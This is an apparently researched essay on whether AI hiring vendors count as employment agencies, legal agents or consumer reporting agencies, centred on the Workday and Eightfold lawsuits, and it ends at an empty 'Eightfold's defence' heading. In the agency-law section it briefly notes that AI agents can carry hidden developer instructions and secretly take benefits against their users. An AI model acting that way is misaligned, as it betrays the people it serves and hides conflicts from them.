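# How AI intermediaries fit or escape legal categories written for human intermediaries

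## Why a legal definition decides who answers for an intermediary's mistakes

An intermediary is a person or company that stands between two others and does the finding, sorting, advising, transmitting or transacting for them. Employment agencies, credit bureaus, stockbrokers, estate agents and publishers do this work, and legislatures have written special rules for most of them. Those rules usually bind only businesses that meet a definition in a statute. Companies now sell artificial intelligence (AI) systems that do some of the same work, such as ranking job applicants, answering medical questions, placing trades, writing advertisements and shopping. When such a system makes a mistake, the person it harmed may have to show that a definition written for human intermediaries covers one of the companies involved. These are usually the AI provider, which builds or supplies the system, and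 the deployer, which uses it on other people, as an employer does when it screens applicants with software it bought.

### Why go-betweens carry extra duties

Part of the reason is that someone who arranges the same kind of deal every day comes to understand the goods and the market better than clients do, and often better than regulators do. Judge (2015) argues this in *Intermediary Influence* from a series of case studies in finance. People hire intermediaries for that expertise, but it also lets intermediaries steer them. In 1975 a change in US regulation made it cheaper for individuals to own shares directly. Direct ownership then fell sharply, while money moved into costly mutual funds. Judge thinks stockbrokers are part of the explanation, because the change cut what they earned on share trades and gave them more reason to push products with higher fees. This fits the evidence that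 people who bought funds through brokers tended to get funds with higher fees and worse performance.

The other familiar worry is loyalty. Six times in 1960, a firm that sold a monthly investment report to about 5,000 subscribers bought shares, recommended them for long-term investment, and sold its own holding at a profit within days, without telling subscribers. In *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Capital Gains Research Bureau, Inc* (1963), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator, could force the firm to disclose the practice without proving that it meant to hurt anyone or that any client had lost money. In the Court's view, it did not matter whether the firm believed its own advice, because Congress had wanted to remove or at least expose conflicts of interest, including those that bias an adviser unconsciously.

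Some intermediaries also make or shape decisions about people who never hired them. A consumer reporting agency gathers or evaluates information about individuals and sells reports on them to lenders, employers and insurers. A lender is the agency's customer and can go elsewhere. *Consumer Data Protection* (2019), a review by the US Congress's audit office, GAO, found that the people in the reports generally cannot choose which agencies hold their information and have no legal right to delete their records, so competition does little for them. In its reasons for the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA), Congress wrote that these agencies have "grave responsibilities" and must exercise them fairly and impartially. A job applicant ranked by an employer's software is in much the same position as the person in a credit file.

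### Definition, duties, enforcement

A status-based duty is a legal duty owed only by those who meet a statute's definition. It works in three steps, as the Investment Advisers Act of 1940, the statute in the 1963 case, shows. First, the Act's definition covers anyone who, for pay, is in the business of advising others on investments, whether in person or through publications. Second, meeting the definition triggers duties, including one not to engage in any practice that operates as a fraud or deceit on clients. Third, someone must be able to enforce those duties, and under the Act the SEC could ask a federal court for an injunction.

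Enforcement differs by statute. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau both police consumer reporting agencies, and the FTC had settled 34 FCRA cases between 2008 and GAO's report. The Fair Debt Collection Practices Act relies partly on lawsuits by debtors. But a claimant who can't show that the intermediary meets the statute's definition can't use any of these means of enforcement, however bad the conduct was.

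Debt collection offers an example that doesn't involve AI. In *Henson v. Santander Consumer USA Inc* (2017), the U.S. Supreme Court considered whether a company that buys other lenders' debts and collects them for itself is a "debt collector" under the Fair Debt Collection Practices Act. All nine justices said no, according to SCOTUSblog's case summary, *Henson v. Santander Consumer USA, Inc*. A debtor might get the same phone call from a hired collector or from a company that had bought the debt, but under this part of the definition, the Act's protections depend on who owns the debt.

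Meeting a legal definition can also protect a company. For example, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act gives online services immunity for content that other people create, so in those cases it is the defendant who argues that the definition applies.

### What a business is and what it does

Courts can read a definition by status or by function. Under a status reading, the court asks what kind of business the defendant is, considering what it sells, how the trade sees it and whether it resembles the firms legislators had in mind. Under a functional reading, the court asks what work the defendant performs, for whom and with what effect. A company that sells applicant-ranking software looks like a software company by status and rather like a recruiter by function.

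Statutes often define a business both by what it is and by what it does. The debt collection Act covers businesses whose principal purpose is collecting debts, which is the first kind of definition, and those who regularly collect debts for someone else, which is the second. In *Henson*, the Court did not decide whether Santander met either definition, because the company's opponents had not properly raised one and the Court had not agreed to take up the other, as the American Bankruptcy Institute (ABI) noted at the time. So even a unanimous ruling on a definition can leave a company's status partly open.

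The main argument for reading legal definitions by function is that most companies would call themselves platforms or tools if doing so let them avoid a duty. Chang (2026) points out in *Algorithm as Agent* that under the common law, a contract that calls a firm an "independent contractor" already does not settle whether the firm is legally an agent. Supporters of broad readings can also cite the 1963 investment case, where the Court said that the Act should be read "flexibly to effectuate its remedial purposes". That precedent is weaker than it looks, because the Court was flexible about the words "fraud or deceit", and the firm's status was never in doubt since it was a registered investment adviser.

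TechTarget's opinion article *The legal mistake courts should avoid in Eightfold AI lawsuit* (2026) argues that courts should not stretch old statutes to cover AI vendors. It argues that hiring software is a tool because it generates outputs when a user asks for them, and that judges should leave new problems to flexible common-law doctrines or to legislatures. Justice Gorsuch offers some support in *Henson*, where he says a judge's job is to "apply, not amend" what legislators wrote. Fairness is also a consideration, since a business should be able to tell in advance which rules bind it, and duties designed for one trade can fit another badly. But calling the product a tool assumes the answer, because the dispute is usually about whether a vendor hands over a tool or performs a service for its customer. The wording of the particular statute will often matter more than a general preference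 for either reading.

### Uber, Airbnb and the degree of control

European judges faced this problem with online platforms before modern AI systems arrived. In 2014 a Barcelona taxi drivers' association sued Uber's Spanish company for unfair competition, because neither the company nor its non-professional drivers held the licences that local taxi rules required. Uber had a possible defence if its service counted as an "information society service", which is roughly a paid service supplied electronically, at a distance and on request. EU law limits how far a member state can restrict such a service based in another member state, but it does not give transport services this protection.

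In *Asociación Profesional Élite Taxi v Uber Systems Spain SL* (2017), the Court of Justice of the European Union accepted that matching drivers with passengers is in principle a separate service from driving them. But the court found that without Uber's app, the drivers would not have offered rides and the passengers would not have found them. It also found that Uber had "decisive influence" over the terms of the ride, because it set at least the maximum fare, took the passenger's money before paying the driver, and could exclude drivers for poor conduct or poor cars. The court concluded that the matching was an integral part of a transport service, which left member states free to regulate it.

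Two years later the Court gave Airbnb the opposite classification, holding that it supplies an information society service. A French association of accommodation businesses had complained that Airbnb was acting as an estate agent without the licence required by the Hoguet Law, a French statute of 1970. *The CJEU Finally Clears the Air(bnb) Regarding Information Society Services* (Van Acker, 2020) explains that whether Airbnb meets the French definition of an estate agent is a question of French law, which nobody asked the Court to answer. The common summary that the Court declined to treat Airbnb as an estate agent is therefore imprecise. The Court also held that France could not enforce the licence rule against Airbnb because it had never notified the European Commission of the rule. The failure to notify mattered only because Airbnb's service was classified as an information society service.

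The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the ruling, *France cannot require Airbnb to hold an estate agent's professional licence* (2019), gives the reasons for the difference. Hosts and guests had other ways to find each other, some of them long-standing. Nothing in the file indicated that Airbnb set or capped rents. It offered a tool for estimating a price, but the host chose what to charge. Airbnb also did not have decisive influence over the choice of hosts or homes.

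Control explains most of the gap between the two rulings, though the test is not clear-cut. Van Acker observes that Airbnb can suspend or fine hosts and cancel bookings, and that the Court seems to have narrowed "decisive influence" to who sets the price. Van Acker also suspects that the judges may have fitted the facts to the theory. BlaBlaCar would be a hard case because the carpooling service suggests a price and lets drivers depart from it only within a range. Software that scores people and leaves the final choice to a customer raises a similar difficulty, since the customer is formally free to ignore the score but may rarely do so.

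A spokesman for the French association told Travel Weekly that France had since brought in newer rules that applied to Airbnb, "just not as a real estate agent".

### Legal agents and AI agents

Control is also central to the law of agency, where AI vocabulary causes the most confusion. A legal agent is a person or company that acts for another, the principal, as lawyers typically do for clients. Under the standard US definition, from the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), both sides must consent, the agent must act on the principal's behalf, and the principal must have the right to control the agent. The Restatement summarizes the common law, and courts regularly consult it.

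The relationship is unusual because an agent can change the principal's legal position, for example by signing a contract that binds the principal. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) stresses that this always involves a third party, who deals with the agent. The agent's power comes with a duty of loyalty. An agent may not use the position to get a benefit from a third party, compete with the principal, or use the principal's property or confidential information for the agent's own purposes. The principal can waive these limits, but only after the agent has disclosed the material facts.

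An AI agent is software that acts toward a goal with limited human direction, and being called an agent does not make it one in law. DeMott and Tan (2025) warn in *An Overview of Agency Doctrine* that the legal definition does not necessarily fit the things that businesses call agents. The first problems are consent and duty. Current law treats AI systems as objects, which can hold neither rights nor duties, according to *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025). There is therefore no duty of loyalty unless a court can find a person or company behind the software who owes it.

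A developer or deployer can give an AI agent hidden instructions that conflict with what its user wants. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) notes that such software seems free to gain benefits in secret, whereas a human agent who did so would be in breach of duty. Disclosure duties are also hard to apply to AI agents. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) points out that researchers cannot yet reliably establish what an AI agent "knows", so it is hard to say what it should have told its user. The company that supplies the software can still be a legal agent itself, which is the theory behind *Mobley v. Workday*, a lawsuit over applicant-screening software.

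### What an early ruling decides

Most US rulings on these questions so far decide a motion to dismiss, an early request to end a lawsuit because the complaint states no valid claim. The judge assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides only whether they amount to a plausible claim. Such a motion "is not meant to resolve disputed facts or test the merits", as the federal appeals judge Gregg Costa wrote in a 2020 opinion.

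So when a judge denies the motion, the ruling means that the statute could cover this defendant if the allegations are true. It does not establish that the software works as the complaint describes, that the company broke the law, or that another judge will read the definition the same way. If the parties then settle, no court may ever decide those questions. Granting the motion can resolve more, because the judge may be ruling that no version of these facts would bring the company within the definition. Even then, the judge may let the plaintiff amend the complaint. *Mobley*, filed in February 2023, was on its third amended complaint by March 2026.

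Plaintiffs suing over AI must plausibly describe how a system treated them before they can demand the documents that would show it. A U.S. Courts study of motions to dismiss cites the legal scholar Robert Bone's concern that people lose at this stage when the defendant holds the critical information, especially in civil rights cases. A dismissal may therefore reflect the plaintiff's limited access to information more than what the software did.

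### Three kinds of accountability gap

An accountability gap arises when AI causes a harm and there is no answerable party, or no effective one, although there would have been if a human intermediary had caused it. A debtor who has no claim against a debt buyer after *Henson* does not face an accountability gap, because the statute's limit is the same whether people or software make the calls.

In the simplest kind of gap, no party is liable. The software cannot owe a duty. The provider argues that it only supplied a tool, and the deployer argues that it never made the decision. If both arguments succeed and no general rule applies, such as negligence, the injured person has nobody to sue. A court can close this gap by interpreting a legal definition to include the provider or the deployer.

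In other cases, the liable party cannot see the fault. An employer answers for discrimination in its own hiring, yet Chang notes that an employer using a "black-box" system cannot inspect the vendor's proprietary decision rules or supervise them as they run. Suing the employer may produce compensation without anyone learning what went wrong. Employers can still audit the outputs, override individual results, switch features off or leave the vendor, so how serious the problem is depends on the contract and on the employer's effort.

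Finally, a person may have a right with no practical remedy. GAO's report gives an example from data security, which also doesn't involve AI. The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act led to standards requiring financial institutions to protect customer records, but the FTC cannot impose civil penalties on companies that violate them. To recover money, the FTC must identify the affected consumers and the monetary harm each may have suffered. That harm can surface years later and be hard to trace to one breach. The 2017 breach at the credit bureau Equifax compromised the records of at least 145.5 million people. A broader definition would not help here, because it is already clear who must protect the records. GAO asked Congress to consider giving the FTC the power to impose civil penalties, but Congress had not done so as of February 2026.

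## Workday and the definition of an employment agency

Derek Mobley is a Black man over forty with anxiety and depression. He has a finance degree from Morehouse, a historically Black college. He alleges that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use Workday's recruiting software and been rejected every time. He says one of the jobs, at Hewlett Packard, matched the work he was already doing there as a contractor, and that another rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. In February 2023 he sued Workday, but not the employers, for discrimination.

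Mobley relied mainly on three federal laws: Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which covers race and sex among other traits, the Age Discrimination in Employment Act (ADEA) and the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA). All three bind employers and employment agencies, and Workday replied that a software vendor is neither. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the first complaint in January 2024 because it did not support any of Mobley's theories about Workday's status, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. Mobley then filed a more detailed complaint. Lin assumed its allegations were true and discussed the definitions at length in her ruling, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024).

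### Finding candidates and screening them

Title VII and the ADA define an employment agency as anyone who regularly undertakes, paid or not, "to procure employees for an employer" or to procure job opportunities for employees. The ADEA's definition covers only procuring employees for an employer. Lin took "procure" to mean "find", as a federal court in Illinois had in 1972.

On that reading, Mobley's own account undercut his claim that Workday was an employment agency. He would see a job advertised on a site such as LinkedIn, click the link and arrive at Workday's platform on the employer's website, so he encountered Workday only after he had chosen the job. The complaint gave no facts suggesting that Workday recruits people or shows them vacancies. It alleged that Workday's systems "source candidates", but Lin found this too bare to count. She dismissed the employment agency claims without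 letting Mobley amend them again.

This reading is functional but narrow. A person hired only to screen applications that an employer had already received would probably fall outside the definition too, and Lin cited an earlier case in which screening did not necessarily make a staffing firm an employment agency. Because the limit is the same for people and software, this part of the ruling does not create an accountability gap.

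### Agents of the employer

Mobley's second argument was that Workday counted as an "employer", which all three laws define to include "any agent" of an employer. Federal appeals courts in other parts of the country had already held that an outside body can itself be liable when an employer gives it a job that employers traditionally do. In one of those cases, *Spirt* (1982), a benefits administrator used mortality tables that led to higher payments for men, and the court held the administrator liable because the employer had delegated responsibility for benefits to it.

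Lin applied the same reasoning to hiring. If the complaint is right, Workday's customers delegated the work of rejecting applicants or moving them on to an interview. She pointed to Workday's website, which advertised "automatically dispositioning or moving candidates forward", and to rejections that arrived in the middle of the night. She thought it made no difference that software did the work. If it did, the administrator in *Spirt* could have escaped liability by selling the employer an automated system that paid women less.

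She also distinguished Workday from vendors that would not be agents. If an employer uses a spreadsheet to sort applicants by birthdate and then drops everyone over forty, or sends its rejections by email, the companies that supply the spreadsheet and the email service take no part in deciding whom to hire. Workday allegedly does take part, because its software recommends some candidates and rejects others.

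These contrasts are easy because the employer makes the whole decision in both examples, but real products mix the employer's rules with the vendor's. Lin later said in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) that Workday would be no different from a spreadsheet if it screened someone only on criteria the employer had picked. That weakens the 1:50 a.m. email as evidence, because an employer's own rule, such as a required licence, could also produce an instant rejection at that hour.

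### The vendor with a secret filter

At the hearing, Lin asked Workday's lawyer about a hypothetical vendor that knowingly sells a tool that screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college, to employers who have no idea it does this. The lawyer accepted that nobody could sue an employer for intentional discrimination unless the employer knew what was happening. Lin concluded that, without agent liability, it appeared nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination, and she called this "the very gap that the agency theory is intended to address".

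The gap is narrower than it first looks, because the employers in her example could still face a disparate-impact claim, which concerns a practice that falls more heavily on a protected group and does not require proof of intent. Mobley's case also differs from the hypothetical. Lin dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination because he had alleged at most that Workday knew its tools had unequal effects, and the law requires more than awareness. Mobley can ask to restore those claims if evidence of intent emerges. For now the case rests on disparate impact, for which employers can also be liable.

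Suing the vendor may still matter a great deal in practice because it can make a pattern of rejections easier to show. Each employer rejected Mobley for one job or a few, so an applicant suing just one of them would have very little evidence of a pattern. In an earlier case, a judge had refused to infer a disparity from "a single data point". Workday, however, was the common factor in more than 100 rejections. Lin compared this to 100 qualified applicants like Mobley all failing to get a job with the same employer, and thought it enough to make a disparate impact plausible.

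Mobley claimed that Workday had aided and abetted discrimination under California law. Such a claim requires an employer that discriminated and a helper that knew about it. The claim failed because Mobley had not accused any particular employer of discriminating, but Judge Lin allowed him to amend it.

### Whether an employer controls software it cannot inspect

Lin's ruling depends on delegation, and she did not cite the *Restatement of Agency*. Chang's September 2026 essay *Algorithm as Agent* tries to ground the result more firmly in the common law. Title VII does not define "agent", and the Supreme Court held in *Nationwide Mutual Insurance Co. v. Darden* (1992) that a common-law term that a statute leaves undefined normally keeps its common-law meaning. Chang therefore divides the Restatement's test into four elements and applies them to Workday.

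Chang considers it undisputed that the employer agrees to the arrangement, since it signs a contract and uploads its vacancies, and that Workday screens applicants on the employer's behalf. Workday shows its own agreement by doing the work. But because the employer cannot inspect the software's decision rules, Workday could argue that the employer lacks control over its work, which would make Workday an independent contractor and not an agent.

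Chang replies that the Restatement requires a right to control, which a principal can hold without using. Its commentary also allows for agents whose professional judgment the principal has no right to direct. In Chang's view, employers hand over the moment-to-moment screening but keep control, because they can still override the results or stop using the vendor. Chang calls this arrangement "Functional Control Inversion".

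The reply's point about professional judgment is more convincing than its appeal to the employer's remaining powers. Clients often cannot follow their tax lawyer's reasoning, yet the lawyer is still their agent. But anyone who subscribes to software, including the employer with the spreadsheet, can cancel it, switch off a feature or ignore its output, so these powers cannot distinguish an agent from a tool. A better sign of agency would be the power to give instructions while the work is under way, which the Restatement's commentary treats as part of control. Lin has not decided how far employers have that power over Workday's scoring, which is a question of fact.

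Chang's account is also in some tension with the July 2024 order. One of Lin's reasons for holding Workday separately liable was that its customers allegedly did not tightly control its tools. That allegation helps Mobley show that suing Workday isn't redundant, but it is awkward for him under a test that requires control. The two positions are compatible, because a company can have a right to control work that it does not closely supervise, but Mobley's lawyers would need evidence of that right.

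### Recommendations that recruiters rarely override

Chang proposes separating agents from tool suppliers by decisional weight, meaning how far an AI output settles a decision in practice. Software that rejects people before any human sees their application carries the most weight, while a database of candidates with no scoring carries none. The publisher of an open AI model isn't an agent either when an employer downloads the model and runs it independently, because the employer has delegated nothing to the publisher.

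A vendor is hardest to classify when a recruiter reviews its recommendations, as with the features of HiredScore, which Workday acquired in 2024. Chang would not call the vendor an agent if recruiters treat the recommendations as one input among several, but would if recruiters can reject them and almost never do. A plaintiff could cite advertising about how much recruiter time the product saves, or statistics showing that nobody below a certain score gets an interview. Chang uses the same scale to explain why the plaintiffs in *Kistler v. Eightfold*, a case about software that only recommends, relied on credit reporting law instead. Chang also uses it to explain why the user remained the decision-maker in *Walters v. OpenAI*, a defamation case.

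The test has the merit of ignoring labels. A contract clause saying that the recruiter always decides would count for little if the recruiter spent two seconds on each file. But a low override rate is ambiguous, since recruiters may have checked the recommendations and agreed with them. The test also makes the vendor's status depend on its customers' habits, so the same product could make Workday an agent of one employer and only a supplier to another.

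That could hurt the applicants the test is meant to help. When Lin allowed applicants to pursue the age claim together in 2025, she reasoned that they shared a central question however much weight each employer gave the recommendations. If agency depends on that weight, Workday has a stronger case for trying each employer's hiring separately. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that the company is already making a version of this argument, saying agency can only be judged job by job because recruiters and hiring managers at each employer decide whom to reject.

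### Workday's objections to agent liability

Workday relied mainly on *Miller v. Maxwell's International Inc.*, a 1993 decision of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court above Lin's. It held that individual supervisors are not personally liable as agents under Title VII and the ADEA. Workday argued that "agent" in these laws only makes employers liable for their agents' actions, and that any wider meaning would make the term "employment agency" redundant.

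Lin held that Workday had raised these points too late, and then rejected them anyway. She said the definitions cover different work, since employment agencies find candidates while an employer's agent carries out the employer's own functions. The court in *Miller* wanted to spare individuals with limited resources from liability, and it saw no need for suits against supervisors because a liable employer would quickly correct them. Neither reason applies to a software company that serves many employers.

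The distinction is sensible, but Lin's argument from the wording of the statutes is still weaker than she suggests. On a plain reading, a supervisor is also "any agent" of an employer, yet the Ninth Circuit declined to read the words that way. Whether "any agent" covers Workday therefore depends partly on the laws' purpose. Chang regards Workday's reading of *Miller* as an outlier and notes that several other appeals courts have applied the agent theory to outside bodies, but the Ninth Circuit could still disagree.

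Workday's other objection, aimed specifically at the age claim, relies on *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, in which the Supreme Court ended *Chevron* deference in June 2024. Under *Chevron*, courts had accepted a federal agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Workday argued that an earlier ruling had relied on such deference to allow job applicants, as well as employees, to bring disparate-impact claims under the ADEA. Lin disagreed in March 2026, and HR Dive reported her view that the end of *Chevron* left the earlier ruling intact.

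Chang argues that *Loper Bright* weakens the agent theory even less, because Lin based that theory on the statute's words and earlier cases and didn't defer to an agency. That seems right. The age claim is more vulnerable, since Workday can also cite decisions from two other federal appeals courts. Losing the age claim would remove a large part of the case but would not affect the race and disability claims or the question of who counts as an agent.

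Workday asked to appeal the age question to the Ninth Circuit immediately. The court refused because it found that an appeal would not "materially advance" the end of the case, according to Mealey's *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit* (July 2026).

### Software that looks for candidates

The employment agency claims failed because Workday allegedly screened people who had found the job themselves. Some of its newer software comes closer to finding candidates for employers. One HiredScore feature, Fetch, shows recruiters past applicants, so a person who applied for one job might be considered for another without having applied for it. In the 2025 order, Lin also quoted Workday's website on "expanding candidate pools" with AI job recommendations.

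Fetch fits "procure" better than screening does, but not perfectly. Workday could argue that the people Fetch finds were already in the employer's files, so the software only brought them back to the employer's attention. Lin also cited a decision limiting the definition to those whose business consists to a significant degree of this kind of work, and one feature in a large product may not meet that test. A tool that searches public profiles and contacts people who have never applied would be much harder to distinguish from a human headhunter. A tool that shows vacancies to job seekers could meet the second half of the definition in Title VII and the ADA, which the ADEA's definition lacks.

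It is less clear how much an applicant would gain by winning the argument over "procure". Title VII bars employment agencies from failing or refusing to refer people on prohibited grounds, which fits a complaint that software never put someone forward. But Workday has argued that Title VII and the ADA do not allow disparate-impact claims against employment agencies, and Lin did not need to decide this. If Workday is right, the applicant would still have to prove intent under those two laws, which Mobley's complaint did not even adequately allege. The agent theory may therefore remain more useful, even for software that finds people.

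### The age collective and the 1.1 billion figure

In May 2025 Lin let Mobley notify other applicants aged 40 and over about the age claim so that they could join it. This is a collective action, which people join only by opting in. The standard at this step is low, roughly whether the applicants' situations are plausibly alike, and Workday can later ask the judge to break up the group.

Workday argued that the group had no members because it does not make "employment recommendations". Lin pointed to Candidate Skills Match, a feature that compares an application with the job posting and reports the match to the employer as strong, good, fair or low. She said that someone rated "low" could count as having been denied a recommendation. She defined the group as applicants whose applications Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened with a result other than a recommendation to hire, if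 either the employer received that result or Workday rejected the applicant automatically. In July 2025 she held that the group also included people whom the HiredScore features had assessed.

The case is often associated with a figure of 1.1 billion applications. Chang describes these as applications that Workday "processed", but the order quotes Workday's statement that "1.1 billion applications were rejected using Workday". The figure is a poor guide to the size of the group because it counts applications, not people. Lin also called it a rough estimate that did not account for the limits in her definition, such as the requirement that AI assessed the application. According to Bot Mutiny, a little over 15,000 people had joined by November 2026.

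### California law and Workday's own conduct

Mobley and three other named plaintiffs later added claims under California's Fair Employment and Housing Act. Lin dismissed these claims in March 2026 because they stated no connection to California, but she let the plaintiffs revise them. She allowed the revised claims to proceed on June 22, 2026 (MLex, *US judge finds Workday must face Calif. discrimination claims over AI hiring*, 2026).

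The plaintiffs allege that Workday designs, maintains and controls its tools from its California headquarters, and that the screening originates there. HR Dive reported that Workday did not challenge those assertions. Lin held that the state law can therefore apply to people who neither live in California nor applied for jobs there.

Another part of the ruling may matter more for AI providers. Workday argued that it could be liable as an agent only if its customers were liable too. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that Lin rejected this argument based on *Raines v. U.S. Healthworks Medical Group*, a 2023 California Supreme Court decision. Under *Raines*, an agent is directly liable for its own part in regulated activities it carries out for an employer. Plaintiffs who sue an agent this way do not have to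 prove that a particular employer broke the law, the requirement that stopped Mobley's aiding and abetting claim. California's 2025 employment regulations now set out a similar rule for automated decisions.

Lin also let a plaintiff with asthma and a history of cancer proceed with an ADA claim that the software can infer illness from signs such as medical leave. She dismissed a claim of bias against Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had not obtained permission to add it, so she did not rule on whether such bias exists. Workday denies all the claims. It told Reuters that its tools look only at job qualifications and do not make hiring decisions "in California or anywhere else" (*Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools*, Claims Journal, 2026).

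### Federal agencies withdraw

The federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) supported the agent theory when Lin first considered it, filing a brief in April 2024 that argued Mobley had plausibly described Workday as an agent. EEOC guidance from 2023 also explained that Title VII's disparate-impact rules apply when employers use algorithms to select people. The agency removed that guidance from its website on January 27, 2025. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules, including those in Title VII.

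None of this changed the statutes. Title VII provides for disparate-impact claims, and private plaintiffs can still bring them. Chang adds that courts may still find the EEOC's 2024 brief persuasive. The larger loss is practical, because more of the enforcement is left to private plaintiffs like Mobley. There had been little litigation over these tools by June 2026, and experts told Reuters this could be partly because many applicants do not know when an employer has used AI on them.

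Private plaintiffs also have trouble getting evidence. In May 2026 a magistrate judge refused to make Workday hand over its bias testing results. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data*, report that attorney-client privilege protected the data because Workday's lawyers had curated it. The plaintiffs can still run their own analysis, but Workday says the data they have obtained does not include applicants' ages and that their expert did not analyze age.

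On November 10, 2026, Workday asked Lin to break up the age collective and to refuse to certify wider classes for race, sex, age and disability. It calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge", and says there is no evidence that its AI ever scored the overwhelming majority of the people who joined. By its count, 112 of the employers named in the applicants' declarations had switched on one of the disputed features and nearly 500 had not, yet applicants reported the same rejections or silence from both groups.

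That comparison shows that a rejection through Workday's platform is weak evidence that its AI was responsible. Determining whether the AI treats older applicants worse would require a different comparison, of how often older and younger applicants succeed when the features are on. Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027.

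## Eightfold and the definition of a consumer reporting agency

On January 20, 2026, job applicants Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik sued Eightfold AI, a California company whose software scores applicants for employers. Kistler has a computer science degree and about 19 years' experience in product and project management. In December 2025 she had applied for two senior product manager jobs at PayPal, through a link whose address included "eightfold.ai/careers", and did not get an interview for either. Like Mobley, the plaintiffs sued the vendor and not the employers, but they do not allege discrimination. Their complaint, *Kistler et al. v. Eightfold AI Inc* (2026), alleges that Eightfold is a consumer reporting agency under the FCRA, as a credit bureau or background-check firm is, and has ignored its duties as one. They make similar claims under California's Investigative Consumer Reporting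 Agencies Act.

The theory appeals to plaintiffs because it doesn't require proof of bias. National Law Review points out that plaintiffs only need to show that Eightfold compiled consumer reports without following the required procedures. An applicant would have the same claim even if their score were fair and accurate.

### What goes into the score

The Match Score runs from 0 to 5 in half-point steps. The *Kistler* complaint reconstructs how it works from Eightfold's publications. A language model first compares the job description with the applicant's résumé, which lets it recognize similar experience under different job titles. The software then works out more specific features, such as how many of the required skills the applicant has, whether the job is a natural next step, and how closely the applicant resembles people who have done the job well. Finally, a model trained on tens of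 millions of past pairings of candidates and jobs turns these features into a prediction, and the employer sees a ranked list of applicants.

According to Insurance Journal (2026), the plaintiffs allege that, in addition to this number, Eightfold's profiles include descriptions such as "team player" and "introvert", rank the quality of a person's education and predict the person's future job titles and employers.

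### Two definitions that depend on each other

Under the FCRA, a company is a consumer reporting agency if it:

- works for fees or dues, or as a nonprofit cooperative;
- regularly assembles or evaluates information on consumers, meaning individuals;
- does this for the purpose of furnishing "consumer reports" to third parties; and
- uses interstate commerce to prepare or furnish them.

Eightfold charges for its product and sells it to large employers across the country, so the first and last elements should be easy to show. The second is harder to show. Either assembling or evaluating is enough, and scoring someone is evaluating them in the ordinary sense of the word. But Eightfold itself must do the assembling or evaluating, and it can argue that employers do the evaluating when they run its software.

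The third element depends on the Act's definition of a consumer report. This is a communication of information by a consumer reporting agency that bears on a person's creditworthiness, credit standing, credit capacity, character, general reputation, personal characteristics or mode of living. The information must also be used, expected to be used or collected as a factor in deciding whether the person is eligible for credit, insurance, employment or certain other purposes.

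A score on a recruiter's screen is a communication, and "introvert" is plainly a personal characteristic. The score itself is more debatable. Eightfold describes it as "not a stand-alone score for a candidate" because it measures the fit between a candidate and a particular job, which does differ from a general rating of someone's character. But the fit depends on conclusions about the person's skills and career, and "bearing on" is a broad phrase, so the plaintiffs seem to have the stronger argument here.

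The plaintiffs have a stronger argument on the requirement that the report be "a factor", since a report need only serve as one in part. A score that a recruiter considers and then overrides would still count. The FCRA therefore suits a case about software that makes recommendations, whose vendor might not count as an agent under the decisional-weight test.

The definitions of "consumer report" and "consumer reporting agency" are circular. A report is a consumer report only if it comes from a consumer reporting agency, and a company is such an agency only if it aims to furnish consumer reports. In practice, a court has to look at what the company sells and how it expects customers to use it.

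### Disclosure, copies and disputes

If Eightfold's scores are consumer reports, an employer has to tell applicants in a separate document that it will obtain a report on them, and it has to get their authorization. Before rejecting anyone even partly because of the report, the employer would have to give the applicant a copy, a description of their rights, and time to respond. Eightfold could supply the report only after the employer had certified that it had taken the first two steps and would follow the rest.

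A consumer reporting agency must itself follow reasonable procedures to make its reports as accurate as possible, show people their files on request, and investigate information they dispute.

These rights would fit some parts of an Eightfold profile better than others. An applicant could correct a missing degree or an old job title that belonged to someone else. Disputing a score of 2.5, or the word "introvert", would be much harder, because there may be no record to check it against. The Act also lets an agency withhold "risk scores or predictors" when it answers a request for someone's file, so an applicant who wrote to Eightfold might receive the underlying data without the Match Score. The copy that the employer must provide before a rejection may be more useful, since it is the report the employer used.

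Kistler and Bhaumik say they have never seen Eightfold's reports on them, and they do not identify a particular error in their profiles. Their FCRA claims are mainly that Eightfold supplied the reports without getting certifications from employers or telling employers about their responsibilities. The plaintiffs can make these allegations without seeing the reports, and the allegations are enough to state a violation if Eightfold is a consumer reporting agency.

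### What a violation would cost

A company that wilfully breaks these rules owes each affected consumer either their actual losses or between $100 and $1,000. It may also owe punitive damages and legal fees. The *Kistler* complaint describes the $100 to $1,000 as due "for each violation", but the Act makes the company liable "to that consumer", which suggests one award per person.

Suppose a court certified a class of 100,000 applicants and found a wilful violation affecting all of them. Eightfold would owe between $10 million and $100 million before punitive damages and fees. If the court decided that only the 30,000 applicants whose profiles contained information from outside sources were the subjects of consumer reports, the range would fall to $3 million to $30 million. If the violation was negligent rather than wilful, each applicant would have to prove an actual loss to recover damages,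 which is difficult for someone who does not know why an employer turned them down.

The proposed national class includes only US residents who applied for US jobs and were evaluated by Eightfold's tools. Eightfold's database of a billion profiles, which National Law Review highlights when discussing possible damages, is therefore a poor guide to what the company could owe. The California statute sets a larger figure, a minimum of $10,000 per person, but does not allow it in class actions.

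### Eightfold's defence

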